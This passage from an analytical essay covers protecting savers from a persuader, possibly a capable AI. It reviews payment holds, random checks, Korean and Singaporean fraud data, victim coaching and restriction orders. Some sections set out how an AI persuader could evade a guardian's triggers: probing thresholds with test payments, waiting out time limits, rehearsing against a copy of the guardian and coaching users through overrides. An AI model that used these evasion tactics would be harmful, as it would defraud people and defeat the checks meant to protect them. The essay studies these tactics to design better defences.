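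The 30-day limit also resets. Once the first two transfers are more than 30 days old, the opening balance is 40,000, so the saver can transfer another 24,000. A month later the saver can transfer another 9,600, for a total of 93,600 in a little over two months. The bank could add a yearly limit, but a year of rent and groceries might use up much of it. The persuader could also get the saver to deposit borrowed money and keep it in the account for a month, which would raise the opening balance and therefore the limit. To prevent this, the bank could exclude recent deposits from the calculation.

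Limiting how much a saver can lose before a hold is triggered does not limit the total loss, because the saver may wait out the hold and pay anyway. Suppose a saver has 100,000, the persuader can take 60,000 without triggering a hold, and a hold saves the remaining money one time in five. The persuader then takes another 32,000 on average after the hold, for a total of 92,000. Halving the allowance to 30,000 would reduce the average total loss only to 86,000. If holds worked four times in five, the same change would reduce it from 68,000 to 44,000. A tighter trigger therefore prevents much more loss when the measure it starts is effective.

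### What greater capability changes

Patience helps against every rule with a time window. The persuader can wait until it no longer counts as a new contact, increase its messages slowly and return when the 30-day limit resets. The delay gives the saver's family more time to notice, but a more capable persuader may be better at keeping the saver from telling them.

Using many identities helps a persuader stay below thresholds that apply to each contact or payee separately, but not below a limit on the total leaving the account, because the bank counts every payment toward that limit, whoever receives it.

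If the guardian reads the conversation, the persuader could benefit from practising on a copy of the guardian. Such practice would not help against a published limit of 60%, because the calculation already assumes that the persuader knows the rule.

A capable persuader can also choose among goals. If the bank limits transfers, the persuader could ask the saver to withdraw cash, take out a loan elsewhere or sign a power of attorney. Protecting one account may just move the harm to whatever the guardian monitors least. The persuader could also spread the harm across more people, for example by taking 1,000 from each of 100,000 savers, which would yield 100 million without coming near any individual's limit. The banks that receive the money would be better placed to detect this than each saver's guardian.

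However capable the persuader is, it can't take money from the account without lowering the balance, and it can't restore the balance or make 30 days pass faster by arguing. These limits resemble the physical laws that constrained the attackers at the water plant, and they hold as long as nobody has the power to grant the saver an exception.

### Keeping the rules secret

Hardt and colleagues warn that keeping a decision rule secret isn't a robust way to stop people from exploiting it, because information can leak and outsiders can often work out the rule from its decisions. A bank that hid its thresholds from persuaders would face the same problem, and a fixed threshold is especially easy to find. A persuader with a few accounts of its own could send test payments and see which ones the bank held. It could halve the range each time and locate a threshold between 0 and 100,000 to the nearest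 1,000 with seven payments.

Secrecy can also increase the defender's own errors. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) uses 20,222 records from the lending site Prosper to compare a lender that publishes a gaming-resistant rule with one that hides the same rule, so that applicants have to guess it from other people's results. Secrecy raised the lender's error rate by about nine percentage points when applicants had seen few results, and by about four points when each had seen 4,096.

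The errors arose because a gaming-resistant rule sets a higher bar that good applicants must make an effort to reach, and those who don't know where the bar is may fall short. When applicants had little information, keeping the rule secret led the lender to reject roughly half of the creditworthy people it would have accepted if they had known it. People with few connections on the site fared worst because they had fewer results to learn from.

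Changing the secret rule often may not help. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) considers people who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones. In the worst case, the decision-maker makes several times more mistakes than if it had revealed the rule. It can make ten times as many if people give each rule nine tenths of the weight of the one after it. The decision-maker can no longer predict how people will respond, because they are responding to rules it has abandoned.

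These results apply only partly to holds. In both models, honest people also adapt to the rule, whereas most bank customers never think about thresholds. Ghalme and colleagues found cases in which secrecy reduced errors, and a hidden threshold would still catch persuaders who don't look for it. A bank can reasonably keep some minor checks private, but when it calculates the worst case, it should assume that a capable persuader knows them.

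### Making holds random

A bank can publish a rule and still make its outcome unpredictable. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives a simple example. Half of the applicants are qualified and half are not. Acceptance is worth 1, and an unqualified applicant can pay 0.5 to look qualified. Under any fixed rule, either everyone gets in or nobody does, so the rule is right half of the time. A random rule can do better by accepting everyone who looks qualified and a random half of the rest. Faking then raises an applicant's chance of acceptance from 50% to 100%. That increase is worth 0.5, which is no more than faking costs, so nobody fakes and the rule is right 75% of the time.

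In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, Geary and Gouk (2025) prove that the best random rule is at least as accurate as the best fixed one, and sometimes more accurate.

The promise is hard to keep. In the example, once nobody is faking, the decision-maker can see who is qualified and would do better by rejecting everyone else. If applicants expect this, they start faking again. Braverman and Garg prove that any random rule that beats the best fixed one is unstable in this way. A bank would therefore need a regulator or an auditor to hold it to the published probabilities. The law may also require the same treatment for people in identical situations, although a random delay is easier to defend than a random refusal.

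In the saver's case, the bank could give every 1,000 sent a 3% chance of triggering a hold. A transfer of 50,000 would then have a 78% chance of triggering a hold, as would 50 transfers of 1,000 combined. The persuader would still prefer small instalments, because each hold would then stop only a small amount. But about 31,000 on average would leave before the first hold, whether the persuader took a week or five years, because there is no monthly allowance to reset. An honest customer who sent 2,000 a month would face a false alarm about every 17 months.

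There is good evidence that unpredictable checks can work. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of drunk-driving checkpoints in the Indian state of Rajasthan. Some police stations always used the best location for catching drunk drivers, and others rotated randomly among the three best. Rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 17% and night-time deaths by 25%, while fixed ones had no significant effect. Drivers quickly learned where the police were and changed their routes.

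But the benefit depended partly on what drivers believed. In the study's simulations, the best campaign given drivers' actual beliefs lasted 100 days, long enough to convince them that the police were checking every road. If drivers had understood the police strategy from the start, the best campaign would have lasted 20 days, with 90% of checkpoints on the preferred road. Randomness may therefore help less against a persuader that already knows the probabilities.

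A drunk driver who is caught risks a fine and the loss of their vehicle, but a persuader whose payment is put on hold loses little if it can convince the saver to wait. A random hold is therefore a weaker deterrent unless it leads to an investigation or a check by a second person. The persuader can also easily explain the hold away by truthfully telling the saver that the bank picks payments at random and that the hold doesn't mean anything is wrong.

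The persuader may also learn from each hold how to get through the next one. According to *Deterring fraud by looking away* (Okat, 2016), an auditor deters fraud better by varying the method of auditing, so that a potential fraudster can't learn its weaknesses. The bank could similarly vary what happens during a hold, requiring a call from staff one time and a relative's approval another. Random checks would also help the bank find frauds that its other rules miss.

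### The case for publishing the rules

If the saver knows that the bank holds transfers above half of the balance, they can recognise an attempt to avoid the rule. Few honest people would advise someone to send 50,000 today, 25,000 tomorrow and 12,500 the day after. The persuader would have to give the saver some reason for doing this, perhaps that it avoids a tedious delay, and a relative who heard the reason might be suspicious. If the rule were secret, the same instalments could look like an ordinary payment plan.

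Publishing the rule also lets honest customers plan large payments around a hold. Researchers can calculate the undetected harm for each bank and compare it with the false alarms, and a regulator can check that the bank applies the rule it announced.

The main drawback of publishing the thresholds is that less capable persuaders no longer have to discover them. This is a serious objection if a rule works only while it is secret. It matters much less for a 30-day limit, because a persuader that knows the limit still can't get more than 60,000 out in that time without triggering a hold. A bank could therefore publish its limits and the probabilities of its random holds, and keep only the individual random draws secret.

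## How fraudsters responded to real triggers

No one has published a test of a highly capable AI persuader against a known payment limit, but human fraudsters have faced several such triggers. The clearest record comes from South Korea, where three cryptocurrency exchanges switched a trigger off and later back on.

### South Korea's withdrawal delay

South Koreans call phone fraud "voice phishing", and it often involves a cryptocurrency exchange. A caller posing as an investigator, a bank or a relative gets the victim to send money to a bank account linked to an exchange. The criminal uses the money to buy cryptocurrency, then moves the coins to another wallet or an overseas company, where they are hard to trace.

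Exchanges began delaying that last step voluntarily in 2019. A new user who deposited Korean won had to wait 72 hours before moving coins off the exchange. The deposit alone triggered the delay, so the exchange didn't have to decide whether the user was honest. Unlike Singapore's hold on emptied accounts, which delays the victim's payment, the Korean rule delays whoever has received the money, giving the victim three days to realise what has happened and ask a bank to freeze the funds.

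Bithumb, Coinone and Korbit dropped their withdrawal delays in the second half of 2024, citing user convenience among other reasons. Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb and Other Exchanges Resume Withdrawal Delay System* reports how often banks then had to suspend payments because of voice phishing.

| Exchange | Delay dropped | Monthly suspensions before | Monthly suspensions after |
|---|---|---|---|
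| Korbit | July 2024 | 0 | 29 |
| Bithumb | September 2024 | 13 | 402 |
| Coinone | October 2024 | 3 | 83 |

At Bithumb, the money involved rose from 26 million won a month to about 1 billion won.

This is a natural experiment, a real-world change that works somewhat like a deliberate experiment. The three exchanges dropped the delay in different months and all saw a rise, so an unrelated event is unlikely to have caused all three. The 31-fold increase at Bithumb is also far too large to be an ordinary fluctuation.

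The episode shows that fraudsters notice when a route becomes easier and start using it within months. It doesn't show how much fraud the delay had been preventing nationwide. The figures count suspensions, so they miss any fraud that nobody reported, and there are no matching figures for exchanges that kept the delay. Some of the criminals who turned up at Bithumb may have moved from another exchange, or may previously have withdrawn stolen money as cash.

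In August 2026, Japan's Financial Services Agency asked every cryptocurrency exchange, whatever its size, to restrict withdrawals for a period after a deposit or purchase. One of its reasons was that criminals tend to target exchanges with weak protections. The request also covers customers who make large or frequent withdrawals soon after a restriction ends, since a criminal could simply wait for it to end.

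### The exemptions

The three Korean exchanges agreed to restore the delay in May 2025. On June 24, all exchanges that trade in won adopted standard terms, according to a press release from their industry alliance, DAXA (2025). Under these terms, a first deposit blocks all cryptocurrency withdrawals for 72 hours, and each later deposit blocks withdrawals worth the same amount for 24 hours.

But each exchange could decide which customers to exempt. The journalist 채 (2026) reports the results of an official inspection in *거래소 출금 지연 뚫렸다…사기계좌 59%가 예외, 송금했다면 은행·거래소·경찰 동시 신고*. From June to September 2025, criminals used 2,526 exchange accounts for fraud, and 1,490 of those accounts (59%) qualified for an exemption. Those 1,490 accounted for 170.5 billion of the 225.7 billion won involved (75.5%).

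The exempt accounts handled an average of about 114 million won each, roughly twice as much as the others. Criminals may have kept their exempt accounts for the largest sums. Accounts with a long history may also have had higher limits, or may have moved more money before anyone froze them.

One exchange based its exemptions on days of trading and membership history, another on the number of deposits and withdrawals, and a third on transaction amounts and any record of financial incidents. The authorities criticised criteria such as length of membership and trading history because criminals can easily meet them. These criteria in effect applied the delay to new accounts, so a criminal could avoid it by being patient.

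Most of the money went through accounts that the delay did not cover, but the 59% figure alone doesn't prove that criminals set out to obtain exemptions. If 59% of ordinary accounts were also exempt, criminals picking accounts at random would have produced the same figure. The authorities could settle this by publishing the exempt share of all active accounts.

Unified criteria took effect in April 2026. Exchanges must consider how often and for how long a customer has traded and how much money has moved through the account, and some conditions rule out an exemption. 채 reports that in a simulation using customers at the end of 2025, the criteria cut the number who qualified to at most 1% of the previous number. Exempt customers also face extra checks at least once a year, including on where their money comes from. Honest customers with an urgent need, such as a liquidation, can still withdraw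 immediately.

No comparable count of exempt fraud accounts since April seems to be public, so it isn't clear whether criminals have also found a way to meet the new criteria.

### Korea's fall in losses since then

*정부 '초국가범죄' 대응 1년···보이스피싱 피해액 57.5%↓* (이, 2026) reports that South Korea had 9,333 voice phishing cases from January to September 2026, half as many as in the same months of 2025. Losses fell by 57.5%, from 986.7 billion to 419.6 billion won.

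The fall in losses seems to have begun before the tighter exemptions took effect, which makes it hard to credit them for it. Losses in 2025 were a record 1.2578 trillion won, according to *보이스피싱 피해 1.2조 역대 최대…"송금 전 차단 체계로 바꿔야* (최, 2026). If both reports use the same series, losses averaged about 110 billion won a month in the first nine months of 2025 and 90 billion in the last three. The new criteria came four months after that.

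Officials give other explanations for the fall. The government credits cooperation among its agencies, which it stepped up after criminals in Cambodia kidnapped and confined South Koreans in 2025. According to 이데일리's *올 들어 보이스피싱 49% 줄어…24시간 상담·번호 선제차단 효과* (2026), the police point to a round-the-clock reporting service and the early blocking of suspicious phone numbers. Banks have also been sharing data on suspected fraud since October 2025. According to Asia Business Daily's *Voice Phishing Information Sharing Blocks 66.3 Billion Won in Damages*, this led to the suspension of 7,009 accounts in nine months. The 66.3 billion won saved accounts for only a small part of the total fall.

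There is even some doubt about whether less stolen money now goes through cryptocurrency. In July 2026, three months after the exemptions narrowed, the regulator's *Rules Change Proposed to Enable Loss Refund from Voice Phishing Scams* (Financial Services Commission, 2026) still described the use of virtual assets in voice phishing as rising, though this may refer to the share of cases or a longer trend.

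The effect of the next change will be just as hard to isolate. The Financial Services Commission's *FSC Introduces Measures to Strengthen Anti-vishing Capabilities in Financial Sector* (2025) reports that virtual-asset exchanges had no legal duty to detect fraud or suspend payments. A law that took effect on October 1, 2026 extends payment suspensions and refunds to them, according to EconoTimes' *South Korea Extends Fraud Recovery Rules to Virtual-Asset Exchanges*. If losses keep falling, the law, the narrower exemptions and the blocked phone numbers will all be possible causes.

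### Speed, and amounts just below a threshold

South Korea introduced a much shorter delay for banks in 2012. From June 26, anyone who received a transfer of 3 million won or more, then about $2,600, had to wait ten minutes before withdrawing it from a cash machine. According to ATM Marketplace's *S Korea makes a move to foil phishing scams* (2012), the regulator introduced the delay because most victims realised immediately after sending the money that they had been deceived, but in about 75% of cases the thieves had withdrawn it within ten minutes.

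The regulator also had data to support the threshold. About 84% of phishing requests were for at least 3 million won, while more than 90% of honest transfers were for less. Transfers that large were therefore more than eight times as common among frauds as among honest payments. Anyone setting a threshold needs numbers like these, but few banks or regulators publish them.

Before the threshold of 3 million won took effect, thieves had no reason to ask for less. If the rule applied to each transfer separately, a thief who wanted 5.8 million won could have avoided it by asking for 2.9 million twice. No public study seems to have checked whether thieves did this. Banks could check by comparing the sizes of fraudulent transfers before and after the rule began. A cluster just below 3 million won that appeared only afterwards would be strong evidence of splitting.

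American law offers indirect evidence that people split payments to stay below a limit, as with the saver's instalments. Banks in the United States must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government, and in 1986 Congress made it a crime to break up deposits to avoid the report, a practice called structuring. The existence of the offence doesn't show how many fraudsters structure their deposits, and a reporting rule is weaker than a hold, since the money moves anyway.

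Thieves can also respond to controls by moving faster. 최 reports that South Korean financial firms froze 57,990 accounts used for fraud in 2021 and 102,307 in 2025. Over the same period, the share of stolen money that victims got back fell from 35.9% to 26.3%, because criminals often forwarded the money or converted it to cryptocurrency before the freeze. A delay that starts automatically when money arrives avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on someone reporting the crime.

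Money still at an exchange can be returned, though often only in part. 서울신문's *7000만원 중 230만원만 돌려받아”… 피싱 피해금, 코인 거래소에 묶였다* (2026) reports that police returned 26.37 billion won stuck at five exchanges. One business owner who had sent 70 million won after seeing an investment pitch on YouTube got back only 2.3 million.

### Singapore's first half of 2026

Singapore's hold on emptied accounts began in October 2025, so the first half of 2026 was its first full half-year. The Singapore Police Force reports that scam losses in that period fell 17.9% from a year earlier, from S$500.2 million to S$410.6 million, and that cases fell 14.4%.

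The timing makes it difficult to credit the hold with the fall in losses. The Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* reports losses of S$913.1 million for the whole of 2025. That leaves about S$413 million for the second half of the year, almost the same as in the first half of 2026. Nearly all of the fall had therefore happened by the second half of 2025, when the hold was in force for only the last 11 weeks. The hold may still have kept losses from rising, but the totals aren't enough to tell.

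Many other things changed too. Courts could sentence scammers to caning from the end of December 2025, and in February 2026 the government limited each person to ten postpaid SIM cards. Police cut off more than 47,500 phone lines linked to scams in six months. The number of scams that began with a phone call fell by about half. This suggests that some of the improvement came from fewer people hearing from scammers, which a hold on payments couldn't have caused directly.

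Self-effected transfers rose from 78.8% to 80.8% of reported scams in a year, although their number fell from roughly 15,500 to 13,600. Their share rose because scams in which thieves get into the account themselves fell even faster, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that persuasion became more effective.

### Cash, gold and couriers

Singapore's police report that victims of scams impersonating government officials continue to deposit cash into scammers' accounts at cash machines or hand it over in person. Scammers also tell victims to give couriers gold, luxury watches bought for the purpose, or a bank card and its PIN. Some victims of investment scams hand over large amounts of cash, believing they are investing it. In January 2024, the FBI warned that couriers were collecting cash and precious metals from fraud victims in the United States.

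One would expect scammers to respond to a hold on digital transfers by having victims hand over cash or gold. Withdrawing cash at a branch doesn't trigger Singapore's rule, and banks can't recall gold. But the police give no figures for handovers, so it is unclear whether handovers have replaced digital transfers or only become more noticeable. The 2025 report listed payment apps and newly opened cryptocurrency accounts as other new routes for the same scams. Scammers seem to keep several methods available and switch between them.

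Losses to scammers impersonating officials, across all routes, fell by 31.7%, to S$90.8 million, and the average loss per case fell from about S$75,000 to S$66,600. If couriers had fully made up for blocked transfers, the average should not have fallen.

Using couriers also has drawbacks for fraudsters that a bank transfer doesn't. Someone has to travel to the victim, can carry only a limited amount and may walk into a police operation. Each collection gives a neighbour or relative a chance to notice a stranger at the door. The saver's guardian should treat a purchase of gold as an irreversible action, like a large cash withdrawal.

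### Displacement or reduction

When a trigger blocks one route, fraudsters may move to another, which criminologists call displacement. A rule that only displaces fraud can look successful in the records of the company that adopted it. The best way to check whether a rule reduced fraud overall is to compare the fall in fraud on the protected route with the rise everywhere else.

Losses from business email compromise in Singapore rose by 193.1%, from S$19.5 million to S$57.3 million, while most other large categories fell, which makes it the obvious candidate for displaced fraud. But the starting point was unusually low because losses had fallen by 60.1% in 2025. The new figure is about 30% above the 2024 average of about S$44 million per half-year. With only 262 cases, a few very large thefts can also change the total a great deal.

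Losses to business email scams rose by about S$38 million, while losses to all other scams fell by about S$127 million. Even if fraudsters switching from other scams caused the entire increase, it would offset only about 30% of the fall. They probably caused less of it, because hacking a supplier's email requires different skills from frightening a retired person over the phone.

Stolen money is also less likely to go into cryptocurrency than it was a year ago. Singapore's cryptocurrency losses fell by 43%, to S$65.5 million. The police think a new tracing team and public warnings may have contributed.

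Singapore's national figures could still miss fraud that moved to other countries. Most of the people who run these scams operate from overseas, and a gang that finds Singapore too difficult can start calling people in another country the same day. Singapore's losses would then fall even if total losses did not. Checking whether total losses had fallen would require figures from several countries that fraudsters treat as alternatives.

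Switching routes usually costs fraudsters money, which is one reason to expect a partial reduction. DAXA (2026) and registered Korean exchanges investigated unregistered dealers that trade cryptocurrency for won outside the official system. The dealers they found charged average fees of 1.5% to 10%. A thief who used one to avoid the withdrawal delay would pay 1.7 million to 11.4 million won on the average sum that passed through an exempt account. That would reduce profits, but probably not enough to make fraudsters stop.

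Judging from the Korean and Singaporean records, fraudsters probably don't move all their activity to other routes when some are blocked, but it is equally hard to find a single rule that works on its own. Losses fell where authorities made many routes more difficult at once. When exchanges dropped their delay, that one easy route was enough to attract fraud. A guardian should therefore focus more on the routes it has left open than on making its best trigger slightly stricter.

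### Human fraudsters as a guide to AI persuaders

Human fraudsters probably adapt less than a capable AI would. They have usually had easier options than defeating the hardest rules. A gang that meets a 72-hour delay can switch to another exchange or call another victim. A persuader that wants one particular saver's 100,000 can't switch victims, so it would have reason to study every rule that applies to that saver.

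An AI system could also have met the old Korean exemption criteria by keeping thousands of accounts active at once and varying their trades to look like those of different people. It could compare every exchange's published terms and detect a change on the day it took effect.

The crime statistics also understate successful adaptation, because they include only discovered frauds. If a persuader convinces the saver that an investment simply failed, the saver may never report the loss to the police. A more capable persuader would presumably succeed at this more often, so the official figures might improve while people lost more.

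The comparison can also exaggerate the danger. Thousands of gangs already try different methods and copy whatever works, so they may find most of the gaps that a single AI would find. An AI also faces obstacles that have little to do with intelligence, such as needing accounts in the names of real people, and couriers if it wants gold. It could hire people or trick them into helping, but any of them might talk to the police.

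A more basic difference is that the Korean delays depend on victims soon realising what has happened, whereas the saver may still believe in the investment after 72 hours. Police could measure how much this matters by recording how long after each payment the victim first suspected fraud. If victims of investment scams typically took weeks, a three-day delay on the receiving account would rarely save their money, even if criminals never found a way around it.

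## Exemptions, overrides and coached users

A trigger can fire on the right payment at the right moment and still fail to stop it, because the saver wants the payment to go through. The saver can dismiss a warning, add the persuader to the phone's contacts, raise the transfer limit, or give the bank a false reason for the payment. A persuader that can teach the saver these workarounds doesn't have to defeat the protections itself.

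### How persuaders coach people

ANZ's *Would I lie to you?* (2026), a warning from one of Australia's largest banks, describes scammers who spend days or weeks preparing victims to mislead bank staff. They coach people putting money into fake cryptocurrency investments to say that nobody is helping them and that they have done their own research. They may also tell victims that the bank doesn't want customers to make money from cryptocurrency, which gives victims a reason to distrust its questions. Some customers enter branches with headphones on or a phone in a pocket while the scammer tells them what to say. ANZ calls this a rising trend but gives no figures.

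Victims describe the same thing in Which?'s *The Psychology of Scams*. The British consumer organisation commissioned 90-minute interviews with 20 people in July and August 2022, five each for impersonation, investment, purchase and romance scams. All had lost at least £500 through bank transfers, and each described the scam in detail.

A woman whom Which? calls Ruth lost £9,000 to a man posing as her bank's fraud department. He told her which screen would appear next and what to press, and talked her through the fraud warning the same way. Another scammer told Bella, who thought she was investing, to leave cryptocurrency out of the payment description because some countries restrict trading in it.

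Aliyah, a 19-year-old student, paid in instalments, which got around her bank's transfer limits. The caller said this would hide the withdrawals from a hacker. He told her a message would appear and promised to remove it before the next instalment. The bank didn't repeat the warning for a payee she had already paid, so she believed he controlled her account.

Predictable protections can therefore make a persuader more credible, which is a drawback of publishing the rules. If the persuader tells the saver on Monday that the bank will hold Tuesday's payment for 24 hours, the hold makes the persuader seem well informed. The bank could reduce this effect by mentioning in the notice that scammers often predict the hold.

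Some victims give the wrong answer without being coached. When a cashier asked Susan whether a request for money was genuine, she was sure it came from her daughter.

Everyone in the study had paid a scammer, so the interviews can't show how often questions and warnings stop a scam, or how common coaching is. Coaching doesn't require a long relationship, though, since Ruth's scammer coached her during a call on a Saturday afternoon.

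### Rules without exceptions

The simplest response is to let nobody opt out or approve recipients in advance, as with Singapore's hold on emptied accounts. A persuader then has no exemption to exploit, whereas the criminals in South Korea did.

The burden falls on people making honest payments. NTU's *To fight scams, banks and the authorities now have more control* (2025), a reprinted CNA news report, quotes a civil servant who needs several days to move his savings to another bank when a fixed deposit matures. He proposes exempting payees that have passed strict checks. A compromise would be to let customers approve a recipient in advance, with the approval taking effect only after a week. Someone buying a house could plan for the wait, and a persuader would gain little from such an approval.

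A rule with no opt-out can still have an override. Customers of the Singaporean bank OCBC can release a held payment early by using their card and PIN at a cash machine, according to its *Shared Responsibility Framework*. This works well against a thief who has stolen only a password. But the saver has the card and PIN, so the persuader can send the saver to the machine.

Exemptions for regular payments create a similar gap. Singapore's hold doesn't apply to recurring standing instructions, and a persuader might ask the saver to set one up. The British bank Monzo offers optional extra checks on large transfers. Monzo's *Added Security* explains that customers must always pass a check when they create or edit a scheduled payment, so the bank doesn't need to delay the payment later.

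### Settings that loosen slowly

A guardian can let users tighten their protection immediately but make them wait before loosening it. The Singapore Police Force reports that major retail banks have added cooling periods for customers who raise their transaction limits or change their contact details. A persuader who gets the contact details changed may be able to divert the bank's alerts.

*Android developer verification* (Forsythe, 2026) describes a longer procedure that Google designed for people who want to install apps from developers it hasn't verified. The user turns on the option in the developer settings, confirms that nobody is coaching them, restarts the phone and waits a day. They then confirm the change with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN.

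A coached user can lie about being coached, but the other steps don't depend on an honest answer. The restart cuts off phone calls and remote access, and the wait gives the user a day to reconsider. After that, the user can allow these apps for seven days or indefinitely. The indefinite option is risky because a persuader who keeps the user convinced for one day can get the block removed permanently. The only remaining protection is then a warning that the user can dismiss.

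Google began rolling out the procedure in August 2026. Android Authority's *Google begins rolling out Android’s controversial new sideloading flow* (2026) describes a reader poll in which 79% of more than 7,300 respondents thought the new rules hurt Android's openness or went too far. Readers of a site about Android probably install unusual apps more often than most people, so the procedure inconveniences them more. Anyone who switches the setting off again can't update apps from unregistered developers. Experts can avoid the wait by using ADB, a tool for developers, but a patient persuader might coach someone through that too.

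Android blocks changes to some settings during a suspicious call. This stops live coaching and rarely gets in the way, since few honest calls require the user to disable a security feature. Bank branches could do something similar by asking customers to end any call and take off their headphones before a large withdrawal. This would stop the live instructions that ANZ's staff have seen, but it wouldn't help if the customer had rehearsed a story at home.

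### A second person who hears from the guardian

Advising the saver to talk to someone may not help, because persuaders often discourage it. Aliyah's caller told her to make sure she was alone, so she asked her sister to leave the room. Another Which? interviewee kept an investment secret because the offer was supposedly limited to ten people. The guardian should therefore contact the second person directly.

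Singapore's compulsory retirement savings scheme, CPF, introduced such a service in the first half of 2026. Members can name up to two people to receive copies of notifications about important transactions, according to the Singapore Police Force. The member gives up some privacy but keeps control of the money. Notifications work best alongside a hold, because otherwise the payment may go through before a relative reads the message.

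Monzo lets a friend approve a payment. Customers set a daily allowance, and Monzo's *How to set up and manage Added Security* lists three possible checks on transfers above it: approval by a trusted contact, being at a saved location such as home, or scanning a secret QR code. Customers must set up at least two but need to pass only one. They can therefore still make a payment while the friend is asleep, and the checks still stop many phone thieves. But a persuaded saver can go home and approve the payment there without the friend knowing. Customers can also change their allowances or disable the feature, so delaying those changes would be valuable.

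A persuader could also get the saver to name an accomplice as the trusted contact. A waiting period before new contacts can approve anything would make this harder, but it would inconvenience someone whose only trusted contact had just died.

### Singapore's restriction orders

Some scam victims still believe the scammer after their family, bank and the police have all warned them. *Second Reading of the Protection From Scams Bill* (Sun, 2025) introduces a bill to deal with such cases. It describes a 64-year-old woman who sent about $400,000 to a man who said he worked on an oil rig and would marry her. She kept paying him for about two years, although the police and her family tried to stop her. At the time, neither the police nor the banks had the legal power to block a victim's payments.

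The Protection from Scams Act, which took effect on July 1, 2025, gave police that power. The law's text, in LawPlayer's *Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2025), allows an officer to issue a restriction order only if the officer has reason to believe that a person will transfer money to a scammer, withdraw cash for one or borrow for a scammer's benefit. The order must also be necessary to protect that person. Sun told parliament that police would use orders only as a last resort, after other attempts to convince the person had failed.

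The order stops all transfers and withdrawals from the person's accounts at the banks it names, and stops those banks from lending the person more money. The person can apply to the police for living expenses. An order lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it up to five times, for up to 30 days each time. It lapses after at most 180 days, even if the person still intends to pay the scammer. Sun said the individual is responsible from then on.

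Unlike most of the measures above, an order requires someone to judge whether the persuader is dishonest. The police are better placed to do this than a guardian on a phone because they can check, for example, whether the receiving account belongs to a known scammer. But the Act covers only cheating and related offences, so it wouldn't stop a persuader who sells the saver a lawful but terrible investment. As passed, it also applied to banks but not to cryptocurrency exchanges or e-wallets.

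Police had expected to issue five to ten orders a month, but by June 30, 2026 they had issued 18, or one and a half a month. It isn't clear whether stubborn victims are rarer than expected or whether police settle more cases without an order. As an example of settling a case this way, Sun described a victim who agrees to let a sibling monitor his transactions through a joint account.

The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026) gives the status of the first 12 orders in mid-February 2026. Nine were still in force, and police had lifted one because they no longer considered the person at risk. The other two had reached the maximum number of extensions. Police had issued only two orders by August 20, 2025, according to The Star's *Scam victims in Singapore lost S$456mil in first half of 2025*. If each extension lasted the full 30 days,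 the two expired orders must have been the first two. In that case, police still didn't consider either person safe after six months of restrictions and police attention.

These cases were unusually stubborn, since police had already tried everything else. But they are a warning about the saver, who may have trusted the persuader for just as long. The government doesn't seem to have published what the two people did with their money afterwards.

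### The autonomy objection

Adults are free to spend their money unwisely, and they don't normally have to justify a payment to their bank. Measures designed for coached users threaten this freedom more than an ordinary warning does, because they work by giving little weight to what the customer says. A bank that expects coaching will distrust a good explanation, but an honest customer may have nothing else to offer. A hold that no argument can lift will also block customers whose arguments are correct. Because fraud is rare, most of the people a broad rule stops will have been right that their payment wasn't fraudulent.

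In the debate on the Act, one member of parliament who supported the bill still called it "highly intrusive". Another, Hazel Poa, suggested letting people opt out, since they have the right to decide how to use their money. About 90% of respondents to the public consultation supported the proposals. That doesn't settle the matter, because most of them probably never expected the police to restrict their own accounts.

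Wrongly restricting an account can also do serious harm. In September 2025, Thailand's cyber police promised to revise their criteria for freezing accounts after vendors and others with no links to scams complained. Those freezes targeted accounts suspected of receiving stolen money, but a wrongly restricted victim would face similar problems. *Speech on Protections from Scams Bill by NCMP Hazel Poa* warned of significant hardship for people who can't reach their money. Ten of the first 12 people under restriction orders had to ask the police for money for daily expenses. The orders also block regular bill payments and joint accounts, because banks say exempting them would be difficult.

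People under an order can appeal to the Commissioner of Police, who can decide without a hearing, and the order stays in force in the meantime. Goh (2026), in *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill*, told parliament that scammers would probably coach the people who lend them accounts on how to win appeals against a new set of orders. The suspicion is reasonable, but coaching makes appeals harder to judge because an innocent person might submit exactly the same appeal.

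Involving a second person creates the most dangerous kind of error. Suppose a woman is planning to leave a violent husband, who is also her trusted contact. A new friend writes to her every day, urges her to keep their conversations secret and helps her pay a deposit on a flat. The guardian detects a new contact, a rise in messages and a large payment to a new payee. Its triggers can't distinguish this friend from a scammer, so it alerts the husband.

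Singapore's government declined to let relatives freeze transactions, and Sun argued that the police are best placed to make an objective decision. Sun described a joint account as an alternative, but in some joint accounts either holder can act alone, so a sibling who is supposed to protect the money could take it.

### Binding oneself in advance

Sun's main reply to the objection was that orders are temporary, and that families and sometimes the government bear part of the cost when someone loses their savings. A stronger reply is that customers can choose their own restrictions before any persuader contacts them, so that the bank enforces their decision instead of overruling it.

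By June 30, 2026, about 589,000 customers in Singapore had used MoneyLock to block digital transfers of almost S$49 billion, an average of about S$83,000 each. Most probably wanted protection from thieves rather than from their own future mistakes, but this uptake suggests that people accept a good deal of inconvenience when they choose it themselves.

It is less obvious why the earlier decision should prevail, since people often change their minds for good reasons. A delay avoids the question, because the later decision prevails if it lasts. The saver could lock 90,000 of the 100,000 and choose a 14-day wait for unlocking, with a sister told immediately about any request. The sister would have no veto, and the saver could still buy a house with two weeks' notice. The persuader would have to keep the saver convinced for two weeks while the sister knew about the request.

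A member of the anti-scam team at DBS, Singapore's largest bank, told CNA that "quite a number of customers" cancel held transfers within 24 hours, including some who had argued with staff. DBS gave no figures. The restriction orders suggest that other people stay convinced for months.

Self-binding helps only people who set it up in time. Banks could ask every new customer to choose a limit, or apply a default that customers can loosen after a delay. A default is harder to defend as the customer's own choice, but it would cover people who never expect anyone to deceive them.

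A controlling partner could also dictate the settings. To make this harder, the bank could ask customers to choose them in private, offer a trained member of staff as the second person, and let customers replace a contact without the contact's permission. The bank would still have to decide whether to tell the old contact. Telling the saver's sister might reveal that the persuader is cutting her out, but telling the violent husband might endanger his wife. Before notifying anyone, the bank could have a trained member of staff speak to the customer alone, much as under English law a solicitor meets a wife without her husband before she guarantees his debts.

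## Persuasion harms that involve no triggering action

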